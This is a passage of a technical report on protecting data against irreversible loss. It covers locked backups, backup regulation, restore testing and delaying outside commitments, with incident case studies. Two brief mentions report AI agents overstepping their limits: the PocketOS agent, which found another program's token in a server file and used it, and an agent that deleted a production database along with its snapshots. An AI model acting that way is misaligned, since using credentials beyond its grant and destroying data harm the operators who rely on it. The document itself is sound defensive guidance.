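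| Separate account, no lock | Copy survives a command sent to the main account | Copy survives unless the thief can get into the second account too | Copy survives an error confined to one account |
| Unplugged drive or tape | Copy survives | Copy survives until someone plugs it in | Copy survives |

An unplugged drive does best in the table, but its backup is only as recent as the last time someone connected it. A firm that updates its drive every Friday could lose a week of work, while a locked cloud copy can be only an hour old. The drive is also exposed while it is connected. The offline rule in NHS Digital's *Backups and Office 365 guidance* therefore requires at least one backup to be offline "at any given time". A firm can meet this rule with two drives if it never connects both at once.

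A replica in another building protects against fire or a power cut but not against deletion, and the same administrator usually controls both copies.

### How write-once storage works

Write-once storage lets people read a file but not change or delete it. Amazon's S3 storage service offers this through Object Lock, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes. The lock applies to one version of a file, so it works only with versioning on. Each locked version has a date until which S3 must keep it, and anyone with permission to set that date can postpone it.

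Whether anyone can move the date earlier depends on the lock's mode. In governance mode, users with a bypass permission can shorten the lock or delete the file. They must include a header (a line of extra instructions) to request the bypass, which should prevent accidental bypasses. But Amazon's web console includes the header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file there without adding it. In compliance mode, no user can shorten the lock or delete the version, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to erase the data early is to delete the AWS account.

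A locked file in S3 can still look deleted. After an ordinary delete request, S3 reports success and places a delete marker on top of the file, but the locked version remains underneath. A corrupted file saved under the same name also hides the good version. Staff restoring a backup after an attack therefore need to look for older versions before they conclude that the copy is lost.

Administrators can give a bucket, S3's container for files, a default lock period. A program that sets its own period for a file overrides the default, so a faulty backup program could lock its copies for one day in a bucket whose default is 35 days. Administrators can prevent this by setting a minimum and a maximum period in the bucket's access policy.

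Object Lock also has two options for people who don't know in advance how long to keep a file. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them, so it offers little protection against an agent with that permission. Under variable retention, an "event hold" keeps moving the end date later, so with a duration of 30 days, the file is always at least 30 days from becoming deletable. The 30 days begin when someone releases the hold. In compliance mode, this works like the delayed deletion described earlier, with a delay that nobody can shorten.

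AWS Backup, a separate service that schedules backups and stores them in vaults, can lock a whole vault. Its lock modes have the same names, but a compliance lock on a vault becomes final only after a grace period. The customer chooses the length of this period, at least 72 hours, and can change or remove the lock until the period ends. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups.

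| Lock | Who can lift it early | When it becomes final | How the data can still disappear early |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | Never | Someone uses the bypass |
| S3, compliance mode | Nobody | As soon as it applies to a version | Someone deletes the AWS account |
| S3, legal hold | Users with permission to set holds | Never | Someone removes the hold and deletes the file |
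| Vault, governance mode | Users with sufficient permissions | Never | Someone removes the lock and deletes the backups |
| Vault, compliance mode | Permitted users during the grace period, then nobody | At the end of the grace period | Someone closes the AWS account and nobody reopens it within 90 days |

Customers can easily end up with a weaker vault lock than they intended. A customer who sets up the lock by command without specifying the length of the grace period gets governance mode. During a grace period, the vault's status already reads "Locked: true", although a permitted user can still remove the lock. An auditor should therefore check both the status and the date on which the lock becomes final.

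A lock on a backup also does nothing to protect its encryption key, which needs the separate safeguards described earlier.

### What the guidance and the law require

In *Offline backups in an online world*, James L (2019), a researcher at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, gave four rules for cloud backups, which cover offline copies, recovery, multiple locations and regular backups. The rule on locations, known as 3-2-1, usually means keeping three copies on two devices, with one off-site. It does not restrict who can delete the copies, so a firm could follow it with three copies in two countries and still lose them all if one administrator's password is enough to delete them.

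NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published in November 2024, concentrates on what an attacker could do with a customer's own credentials. It sets out five principles:

1. Backups should withstand attempts to destroy them. The service can refuse all deletions, delay them, keep deleted copies recoverable, or accept destructive requests only through a separate channel agreed in advance.
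2. Nobody should be able to shut the customer out. An attacker who deletes every account that can reach the backups has no need to delete the backups.
3. The customer should be able to restore an older version if later ones are corrupt.
4. The customer should protect the encryption keys, for instance by printing a master key and putting it in a safe.
5. The service should raise an alert when someone attempts a significant change, such as a mass deletion or a new retention period, or when backups stop.

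Under the third principle, NCSC advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of them. Suppose a service keeps the latest 30 backups and normally makes one a day. An attacker who corrupts the data and then triggers 30 backups in an afternoon causes the service to delete every good copy, without ever issuing a delete command. An agent that retries a backup job in a loop could do the same by accident. If the service instead keeps every backup for 30 days, the good copies remain after the extra backups are made, though storing the extras costs money.

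NCSC adds that alerts should reach the customer even if an attacker controls the customer's own systems, including its email.

The European Union requires some separation by law for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the storage vendor FAST LTA's article *DORA* (2026). Under Article 12 of the act (EUR-Lex), a firm that restores backups using its own systems must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. It must also protect those systems from unauthorised access and corruption, and periodically test its backup and restoration procedures. Some small firms follow simpler rules that still require backups.

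The act doesn't define the source system or the firm's own systems. The EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA) answered a question about these terms in *DORA038*, saying that the firm should restore on systems that it fully controls and that are "not directly connected with the main one". That rules out restoring onto the damaged machines, or onto connected machines that the same fault or intruder could reach. But neither the article nor the answer mentions time locks or requires different people to hold the credentials. A firm could arguably comply by keeping two unconnected systems, even if one administrator could erase both.

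### How UniSuper recovered its data

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that managed over 135 billion Australian dollars for more than 647,000 members in March 2024. It ran many of its systems on a private cloud, a group of servers that Google Cloud reserved for it. In May 2024, Google Cloud's systems deleted that private cloud.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. Nobody knew that the tool would then default to a fixed one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning.

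The companies' first explanation was somewhat misleading about what was deleted. On 8 May, UniSuper (2024) and Google Cloud jointly said that UniSuper had duplicate systems in two "geographies" and that the deletion affected both. Google later reported that the deletion affected one private cloud spread over two zones, which are separate sites within a single region. UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google account were unaffected. UniSuper now refers readers of the joint statement to Google's later account. Either way, the duplication failed because both copies belonged to one subscription.

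UniSuper had backups with another provider, which minimised data loss, according to the joint statement. Google reports that backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, also survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery. Google's account contradicts The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), first published eight days earlier, which claimed that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without the outside copy. The outside copy was still valuable, because nobody could be sure in the first days how far the deletion had spread. The companies have not said how much of the data came from each set of backups.

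Recovery took two weeks. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage* reports that members lost access on the evening of 1 May. UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) records that they could log in again on 9 May, use most online services by 13 May and use all of them on 15 May. Pension payments and investment continued throughout. The backups held the data, but the teams also had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, the network, the security settings and the applications. The deletion counts as reversible for UniSuper working with Google if recovery may take two weeks, but not if it must finish within a day.

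The joint statement said only that the backups had "minimised" data loss, so it was unclear whether any data had been lost. After an independent audit, UniSuper's chief technology officer said in *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) that no member data was lost.

The UniSuper case better supports requiring backups that no operator or agent can erase than forbidding a list of commands. Nobody at UniSuper gave a command to delete anything, so blocking destructive commands from its operators or agents would not have prevented the loss. The loss happened because someone at Google left a field blank, which no list of destructive commands would include. The separate backups worked even though nobody had foreseen this way of losing the data.

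A provider can also cut off a customer without deleting anything. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, which took Railway's systems offline, as The Pragmatic Engineer noted when republishing the UniSuper article. Backups inside a blocked account may be intact, but the customer cannot use them until the provider lifts the block.

### Finding the smallest set of credentials that can destroy everything

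An organisation can test its own arrangements by asking how few credentials someone would need to destroy every copy of its data. For each copy $i$, including the live data, let $\mathcal{D}_i$ be the list of credential sets that are enough to destroy it. The answer is the size of the smallest set $S$ that covers every copy:

$$m = \min\{\,|S| : \text{for every copy } i,\ S \text{ contains some } D \in \mathcal{D}_i\,\}.$$

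If $m$ is 1, a single stolen password or confused agent can destroy everything. A copy is destroyed once nobody can read it, so the list for each copy must include credentials that can destroy its key, lift its lock or close its account.

A hypothetical firm sells machine parts and has a 200-gigabyte database. An AI agent maintains the servers with its own token. A backup program uses a different token to export the database to a storage bucket every week.

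| Copy | Any one of these can destroy it |
|---|---|
| Live database | Administrator's login, agent's token |
| Replica | Administrator's login, agent's token |
| Nightly snapshots | Administrator's login, agent's token |
| Weekly export | Administrator's login, backup program's token |

The firm has four copies, but $m$ is 1, because the administrator's login can destroy them all. The agent's own token gives it no access to the weekly export, but if the agent can read a server file that contains the backup program's token, it can use that token too. The PocketOS agent found its token this way. The firm should therefore count everything a credential can be used to reach, including anything it can reach by resetting a password.

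The firm now opens a second account and has the backup program put a full copy there every night under a 35-day compliance lock. The program's token can add and lock files but cannot delete them. The root login to the second account needs a physical security key, which the finance director keeps in a safe. The only way to destroy the locked copies early is to use that login to delete the account. An attacker would need both the administrator's login and the finance director's key, so $m$ rises to 2.

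Even if the firm keeps locked copies in a second account, small oversights can let one administrator destroy all the backups. If the firm encrypted the locked copies with a key from the main account, the administrator could make them unreadable by deleting that key. If password resets for both accounts go to a mailbox that the administrator controls, the administrator may be able to log in to both. The administrator may also be able to close both accounts if the firm groups them under a parent account that the administrator can use.

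The number also depends on time. Suppose the firm erases each copy when its lock ends, to save money. The administrator, or a thief with the same login, can switch off the nightly backup, wait 35 days until the last locked copy is gone, and then destroy everything else. The firm is therefore safe against one credential only if somebody notices in that time that backups have stopped. It could alert the finance director after any night without a new copy, and keep the newest copies until newer ones have passed a test.

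The protection a second credential adds depends on how separate it is from the first. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing each credential in a year, and the two thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 percent. If the administrator stores both on one laptop, and a thief who steals the first therefore also gets the second one time in five, the chance is 0.2 percent, twenty times as high.

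The provider belongs on the list too. Both accounts are with the same company, so the firm could lose every copy at once in a fault or dispute that affected all its accounts. A second account would probably protect against an error like the one at UniSuper, which was confined to a single subscription. To guard against losing both accounts, the firm could copy the database to a drive each month and keep the drive in the safe. It would then lose at most a month of orders.

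### The cost of locking the wrong data

A compliance lock is itself an irreversible operation. If the firm locks the wrong files, or locks the right ones for too long, it has to keep them and pay to store them. AWS sets no maximum lock length, and according to AWS's *Object Lock*, a single batch job can lock billions of files. In a vault, a backup with retention set to "Always" stays forever once the grace period ends. An agent that can set locks without limit can therefore commit its employer to unlimited storage costs.

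Toor lists a 2026 price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes of S3 standard storage in the eastern United States. At that price, the firm pays $161 a month to keep 35 nightly copies of 200 gigabytes each, or 7,000 gigabytes in total. Requests and transfers between regions cost extra, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*.

Suppose an update to the backup program makes it read "35" as years instead of days, and nobody notices for 30 nights. By then the firm has locked 6,000 gigabytes until the 2060s. Storage costs $138 a month, or $57,960 over 35 years at today's price. The same copies would have cost about $159 if their locks had ended after 35 days. The lock stays with a file when it moves, so the firm could cut the bill to about $2,500 by moving the copies to Amazon's cheapest archive storage, at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month.

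The firm also has a clumsy way out. The finance director could open a third account, copy the backups the firm still needs into it under correct locks, and delete the second account with everything in it. This is practical only because the second account contains nothing but backups. A firm that locked files in its main account would have to move its entire business out of that account first.

Besides costing money, the wrongly locked files might contain passwords, or personal details that the law requires the firm to erase. Crypto-shredding would help with the personal details only if the firm had set it up beforehand.

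A limit on the lock period answers most of the objection. A firm that locks $V$ gigabytes for at most $R$ months, at a monthly price of $p$ per gigabyte, can owe at most $pVR$ for storing them. With a maximum of 40 days in the bucket's policy, the 30 nights of mistaken locks could have cost at most about $180. In practice, S3 would have refused the first upload with a lock date in the 2060s, and the finance director would have received the alert for a missing backup the next morning. A minimum of 30 days in the same policy would stop the program from locking copies too briefly.

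Some firms need longer locks, for example because the law requires them to keep financial records for seven years. They can first test the settings in governance mode, where someone with the bypass permission can correct a mistake. For a vault, they can set a grace period long enough to cover a full backup cycle. A person should approve the final lock, as with any other irreversible operation, and an agent should be able to apply only short locks, up to a fixed maximum.

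## Testing that the data can be restored

A locked backup is safe from deletion, but it may still be empty, out of date or too slow to restore. Staff often discover such faults only when they need the data. GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store code and track their work, discovered faults in its backups after an engineer deleted its main database by mistake on 31 January 2017. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made that afternoon for another purpose.

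### How GitLab deleted its own database

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a site with two database servers. The primary handled every request, and the secondary was a replica held in reserve. At about 17:20 UTC, an engineer copied the live database into the staging environment to test a way of sharing the load among several servers. The copy normally ran automatically at 01:00, but the engineer wanted fresher data.

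Database load rose sharply from about 19:00. Spammers caused some of it, and the rest came from a background job deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal. By 23:00 the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, because the primary had discarded parts of the write-ahead log that the secondary still needed. GitLab didn't archive the log, so its engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand.

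To do this, they had to empty the secondary's data directory and run a program that copies the database from the primary. An engineer emptied the directory and ran the program, but it seemed to hang. The engineers changed two settings and restarted the primary, with the same result. The program was working normally, since it waits silently until the primary begins to send data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual explained this clearly.

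At about 23:30, an engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind and wiped the directory again, but on the primary by mistake. According to the statement that GitLab (2017) published the next day, the engineer had planned to stop work for the night but stayed on because of the replication problems. The engineer noticed the mistake after a second or two and stopped the command, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes remained.

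### Why most of the recovery routes failed

The postmortem lists four recovery procedures. Retellings often say five, a number from GitLab's earlier statement that none of its five "backup/replication techniques" worked reliably.

| Procedure | What it should have provided | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Database dump to Amazon S3 | A copy up to 24 hours old | An empty storage bucket |
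| Snapshot loaded into staging | A copy up to 24 hours old | The automatic copy and the engineer's copy from 17:20 |
| Azure disk snapshots | A copy of each disk up to 24 hours old | Nobody had enabled them for the database servers |
| Replication to the secondary | A nearly current copy | The engineers had already wiped the secondary |

A dump exports a database's contents to a file. GitLab's database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but its dumps used version 9.2, which stops with an error when run on a newer database. GitLab's software chose the version by checking the server's data directory, and defaulted to 9.2 if it found no version there. The dumps ran on an application server, which had no data directory.

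The scheduler sent an email after each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the authentication it required, so nobody at GitLab knew that the dumps were failing. An automatic clean-up was also deleting old dumps, which probably explains why the bucket was empty. A rule against deleting the last good backup until a newer one had passed a test would have left GitLab with at least an old dump.

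GitLab hadn't enabled Azure's disk snapshots for its databases because staff assumed the other backup procedures were sufficient. These snapshots could also be slow to restore. Copying one between storage accounts had once taken over a week.

### Six hours of lost data and eighteen hours of copying

The recovery point was 17:20 and the deletion happened at about 23:30, so GitLab lost about six hours and ten minutes of changes. Without the engineer's extra copy, staff would have had to use the 01:00 copy and lost 22 and a half hours. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived, and GitLab later used it to recreate the missing projects in a basic form, without their issues or other records.

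The recovery time depended mostly on how fast staff could copy the database from staging to production. Copying $S$ gigabytes at $r$ megabits per second takes

$$t = \frac{8000\,S}{r} \text{ seconds}.$$

GitLab reported a copying speed of around 60 megabits per second, because staging used cheap disks that Azure throttled. At that speed, 300 gigabytes takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. GitLab reported that the copying took around 18 hours, which implies an average of only 37 megabits per second. The timeline in GitLab's earlier statement suggests that copying began at about 00:55, and the database was back by 17:00, so 16 hours and 41 megabits per second may be more accurate. Staff also planned to copy a second version of the data in parallel, which may have slowed both copies. A single timed rehearsal would have shown that copying the data this way took most of a day.

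To avoid making the loss worse, the engineers backed up the staging database before using it, since it was now the best copy they had. They also saved what remained on the primary.

The staff also had to restore webhooks, which are addresses to which GitLab.com sends a message when something changes in a project. The staging procedure removes them so that tests don't send messages to customers' systems. The staff therefore set up a second database from the same snapshot without removing the webhooks, then copied them into the restored database.

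Finally, GitLab moved the counters that number new records forward by 100,000, so that new records would not reuse the numbers of those created between the 17:20 copy and the deletion. Emails and other websites might still link to a lost comment, and if a new comment had taken its number, those links would have led to the wrong comment. GitLab.com came back online at 18:14 on 1 February, almost 19 hours after the deletion.

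### Recovery instead of blocked commands

GitLab decided to focus on improving recovery and making it clearer which server an engineer was using, rather than on blocking certain commands. It argued that a safer version of the delete command would protect against one kind of mistake but not against disk corruption or the many other ways of losing data. *Database Incident*, a copy of the team's live notes saved by zph (2017), includes a suggested to-do item to forbid the delete command on the database directory, with the comment "Unsure if this is feasible, or necessary once we have proper backups".

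The case supports this conclusion only in part. The table compares what different precautions would have saved that night.

| Precaution | Changes lost |
|---|---|
| Automatic staging copy only | 22.5 hours |
| The engineer's extra copy, as happened | About 6 hours |
| Working daily dumps as well | About 6 hours, or less if the dump was newer than 17:20 |
| Hourly snapshots | Up to 1 hour |
| Continuous archiving of the log | Only changes not yet archived |
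| A block on wiping the primary | None |

Repairing the dumps might not have saved any more data, because a daily dump is 12 hours old on average. A block on the command would have prevented both the loss and the outage. The block would have needed to check which server was the primary, since the engineers had a good reason to run the same command on the secondary.

Archiving the log would probably have prevented this mistake, as well as limiting the damage from others. The secondary could have fetched the missing parts from the archive, so nobody would have needed to wipe a directory.

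In October 2018, a user deleted a label from one of GitLab's own projects, which also removed its links to issues and proposed code changes. Restricting engineers' commands would not have prevented the loss, because the user was using an ordinary feature of the site. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes the repair. The company had a replica of its database that applied every change eight hours late. Engineers paused the replica, let it catch up to a point just before the deletion, and copied the label and its links back into the live database.

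The repair took 90 minutes, including 50 minutes to replay the log at 110 gigabytes an hour. Fetching a full backup of about 2 terabytes would have taken roughly five hours, and GitLab would then have had to replay up to 24 hours of changes. The delayed replica works only if somebody notices the mistake within eight hours, so GitLab still needed ordinary backups for mistakes noticed later.

Blocking a destructive command and testing backups therefore protect data in different ways. GitLab could reasonably have blocked the command to wipe a working primary database, since engineers almost never need it. But requiring a recent, tested backup would have exposed the empty backup bucket before that night, whatever command anyone later ran.

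### How Google restored deleted music from tape

In 2012 Google recovered from a larger loss that had gone unnoticed for a month. Google Music stored songs that users had bought or uploaded, and a program erased songs after users deleted them. A new version of the program first ran on 6 February. On 6 March a user reported that the player was skipping songs, and two days later Google found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. The program worked in stages, and a later stage could delete the wrong songs if an earlier one ran late, which became more likely as the service grew.

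Google kept backup tapes of the audio at other sites, and staff found 436,223 of the missing tracks on them. They had to divide the recovery into 5,475 restore jobs. Typing the commands at one a minute would have taken nearly four days, so engineers wrote a program to submit them. The jobs needed 5,337 tapes, which arrived by truck.

The company's annual disaster exercise had taken place just weeks before. The staff used a new tool from that exercise to find which tapes held which songs. Past exercises had also shown that, for a restoration of this size, people could load tapes hundreds of times faster than the tape library's robots.

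The recovery still took longer than the two days Google had estimated. A contractor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery. Another 17 tapes were bad, but Google could reconstruct their contents from redundant data on other tapes. Over 99.95 percent of the restore work was complete by the morning of 11 March, but an unrelated emergency then occupied the music team for two days. Users got all 436,223 tracks back on 13 March.

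Google gives the total as 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 million gigabytes. That is about 3.4 gigabytes per track, far too much for a song, so the figure presumably includes other data that staff had to read from the tapes. By reading many tapes in parallel, Google averaged about 28,000 megabits per second over the five days of actual recovery work, about 750 times GitLab's average.

About 161,000 tracks, roughly 27 percent of the total, were not on the tapes because the faulty program had deleted them before Google could back them up. Most were bought or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from its store. For the rest, it instructed the music software on users' devices to upload the files again, which took more than a week. Testing the tapes could not have recovered these files if Google had held the only copies.

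Rehearsal also made recovery times more predictable. When Gmail lost a large amount of mail in February 2011, Google had already simulated restoring lost mail many times. Staff could estimate how long the restoration would take, and they restored every account within several hours of that estimate.

### Making restoration routine

The first step is to name a person responsible. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested its dumps because nobody owned the procedure, and its fixes included appointing an owner for data durability. The owner needs authority to delay other work when a test fails, because backups bring no visible benefit on an ordinary day.

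The owner then has to decide how often to test. Suppose that backups stop working $\lambda$ times a year on average, at random moments, and that staff discover this only through a test and repair the fault at once. If $P$ is the number of years between tests, the share of time without a working backup is

$$B = 1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda P}}{\lambda P}.$$

With two breakdowns a year, the results are as follows.

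| Time between tests | Share of time without a working backup |
|---|---|
| One year | 57% |
| Three months | 21% |
| One week | 1.9% |
| One day | 0.27% |

A yearly test gives little assurance under these assumptions, and daily tests are practical only if a program runs them. GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups* describes two automatic restorations of the production database each day. One starts soon after the daily full backup should have finished and tests the new copy. The other starts around midnight, just after the next full backup begins, so it must replay most of a day's log and will fail if part of it is missing.

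A test should also check the restored data. An empty database can start without an error, and a count of records may look normal in a copy that is six months old. The age of the newest record is a better check. GitLab now restores a randomly chosen disk of customers' code every hour and looks for recent changes. It also runs queries on its restored databases every day. Random selection also tests older backups, which staff would need if they discovered a mistake late.

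Each test should record how long the restoration took, because restoring takes longer as data grows. In September 2021, GitLab's database was about 14 tebibytes (a tebibyte is roughly 1.1 terabytes). Fetching a full backup would take between 7 and 9.3 hours at the 1.5 to 2 tebibytes an hour that GitLab expected, and almost 24 days at the 2017 speed of 60 megabits per second. According to its document *Database*, GitLab now sets a maximum recovery time of eight hours and relies mainly on hourly disk snapshots. Every three months, staff simulate a disaster and measure the recovery time and recovery point.

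An alarm must work even when the program that should raise it has failed. GitLab's emails about failures were rejected, and staff could not distinguish the lack of emails from success. Its restore tests now send a message to an outside service each time they succeed. If the messages stop, the service alerts staff, so the alarm also goes off when the mail system breaks or a test never starts.

Staff should also respond more urgently the longer a backup has been missing. Facebook's *Under the hood automated backups* (2013) describes a system that scores each database by cubing the number of days it has gone without a backup. A database scores 1 point after one day and 27 after three, so fifty databases that have each gone three days without a backup score 1,350 in total.

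Testing services can miss a missing backup. AWS's *Restore testing* describes a service that restores backups on a schedule, times each job and then deletes the restored copy. If a database has no backup from the chosen period, the service leaves it out of the test, so an owner who looks only for failed tests would not learn that it has no backup. A separate check has to compare the databases that need backups with those that passed the test.

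Restore tests can destroy data. In March 2019, an engineer at the University of Cambridge was testing a new recovery process for the university's GitLab system. A programming error had changed the default target from the test system to the live one, and the test replaced the live data with an older backup. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) puts the loss at about 22 hours of data. Staff had a backup from just before the accident, but were unsure whether it captured the system before or after the restoration. By the time they knew, users had begun repairing their projects, so the university offered the newer backup as a separate site from which people could copy their work.

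Cambridge removed the default target and made operators type the target's name. A program that runs tests every night will use whatever name is in its script, so it needs a stronger limit. AWS recommends a separate account for restore tests. If the test program's credentials can read backups but cannot write to the live system, a restore mistakenly directed at the live system will fail without destroying data.

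Even a successful restore test doesn't show that the backup would survive the loss of the original. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted an online course platform's database and its automatic snapshots. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, admits in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* to assuming that the snapshots would remain and never fully testing a restore. AWS found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

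The owner now has a program that restores the database every night, runs a query on it and keeps the result until the next night's copy is ready. This test would have passed the night before the deletion, because the snapshots were still there. To discover that deleting the database would also delete them, alexeyondata would have had to create a scratch database with the same settings, let AWS take a snapshot, delete the scratch database and try to restore it.

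## Delaying commitments to the outside world

Restoring yesterday's backup removes a payment from a company's own records but does not bring the money back from the recipient's bank. Nor does it reverse any other external commitment, meaning an effect on parties outside the system. Sold shares still belong to the buyer, a sent message stays in the recipient's mailbox, a withdrawn software package stays on every computer that has already installed it, and people who have read a secret still know it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, explains that such effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's actions.

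Restoring a backup can repeat a commitment. If the restored records show a paid invoice as unpaid, the payment program will pay it again. GitLab removed the webhooks from its staging copy for a similar reason.

The work before a commitment is usually easy to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for grading what financial firms' agents may do, classes drafting a regulatory filing as fully reversible and submitting it as irreversible, although the document may be identical. An agent can therefore prepare payments and messages freely if something else controls when they are sent.

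### Releasing output only when it is safe

A transaction is a group of changes that a system makes completely or not at all. The system either commits, which makes the changes final, or aborts, which discards them. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions into three kinds by what an abort requires. The system need not undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates. It cannot undo real actions, such as dispensing cash.

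Gray proposed postponing real actions until the transaction commits. The system keeps a numbered list of these actions, and if it crashes while carrying them out, it can use the numbers to resume without repeating any.

Systems that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state follow a related rule, called output commit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which cannot take back money it has dispensed. Suppose a bank's program saves its state at 12:00, pays out £100 at 12:03 and crashes at 12:04. It restarts from the 12:00 state, in which the customer's balance still includes the £100. To prevent this, the program must make sure before releasing any output that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. In this example, it would save a record of the withdrawal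 before dispensing the notes. It should also save incoming requests before acting on them, because it may be impossible to resend them. Following the rule delays each output.

Output commit keeps a system's records consistent with what it has already done in the outside world, but it does not check whether the output was right. A payment to the wrong supplier satisfies the rule as long as the program has safely recorded it, so a safety limit must also include a check of the payment before release.

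### When a chain of bookings fails

Some tasks cannot wait for a single commit because each step is a commitment to a different company. Gray's example is a travel agent, who cannot unilaterally cancel a booking that an airline has completed and has to run a compensating transaction instead. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) named such a sequence of transactions a saga. Either every transaction in it completes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. Other transactions can run between the steps, so a long task does not hold up shorter ones.

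Suppose an agent books a trip to a conference. It reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then finds that the conference has no tickets left. The traveller does not want to go without a ticket, so the agent starts to cancel the reservations.

| Step | Price | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | £400 | Cancel for a full refund | £400 returned |
| Hotel | £300 | Cancel for a £50 fee | £250 returned |
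| Car | £120 | Cancel through the rental company's website | The request fails |
| Conference ticket | £200 | None, since the ticket is non-refundable | The agent bought no ticket |
| Confirmation email | Free | None | The agent sent no email |

The traveller has lost £50 and may lose another £120. The agent should try again to cancel the car, but it may be unable to determine whether the first request failed or only the reply was lost. Cancellation must therefore be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. Repeating a booking request that lacks this property could reserve two cars. If the retries also fail, a person has to phone the rental company. Gray foresaw this case and suggested that the compensating transaction might simply send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

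Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, guidance for designers of cloud software, recommends putting irreversible steps after all critical checks. In its travel-booking example, the confirmation email comes last, so the traveller never receives confirmation of a trip that does not exist. Microsoft also advises letting the customer decide whether to cancel, because someone who cannot get a room at one hotel may want to book another and keep their flights.

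The other steps can also go in a better order. Let $f_i$ be the chance that step $i$ fails and $c_i$ the cost of compensating for it after it succeeds. If the chances are independent and the costs are fixed, step $i$ should come before step $j$ when

$$c_i\,\frac{1-f_i}{f_i} < c_j\,\frac{1-f_j}{f_j}.$$

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the conference has no tickets and a 2 percent chance that the hotel has no rooms. Booking the hotel first risks paying its £50 fee if the ticket is unavailable, an expected loss of $0.98 \times 0.30 \times 50 = £14.70$. Buying the ticket first risks wasting £200 if the hotel is full, an expected loss of $0.70 \times 0.02 \times 200 = £2.80$. The agent should buy the non-refundable ticket first, because it is the step more likely to fail.

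Compensation also depends on knowing which commitments to compensate for. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. A shop that later finds a wrong postcode can then list the delivery charges based on it instead of searching every order.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares compensation with holding output back. Its software lets an agent make refundable bookings at once but queues emails and transfers until the whole transaction commits. In one test, faults and cancellations meant that 500 messages should not have been sent. Compensation alone let 400 of them through, and a method that restarts from a saved state and repeats failed calls let through 200. Holding messages until commit stopped all 500 and still delivered all 500 messages in a matching set that should have been sent. Two older designs did equally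 well once the researchers had adapted them to email.

The result depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. A queue also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both don't. If a transaction ends with a bank transfer and an email, the transfer may go through and the email may then fail permanently. Only the services that carry out the actions could prevent this, by offering a way to prepare both before finalising either.

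### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, accidentally sent millions of orders to the stock market and lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, published its findings in a 2013 order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight was adding a feature to the program for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should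 stop, without retesting Power Peg afterwards.

From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after they had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short, which it would have to buy back later. Knight could not restore the state before the trades. It could only close the positions at market prices, and that compensation cost it the $460 million. This did not compensate other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the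 trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

An attempt to undo the software change made the losses worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but orders carrying the flag were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Reinstalling an earlier version is normally a safe way to reverse a faulty update, but here the earlier version still contained Power Peg.

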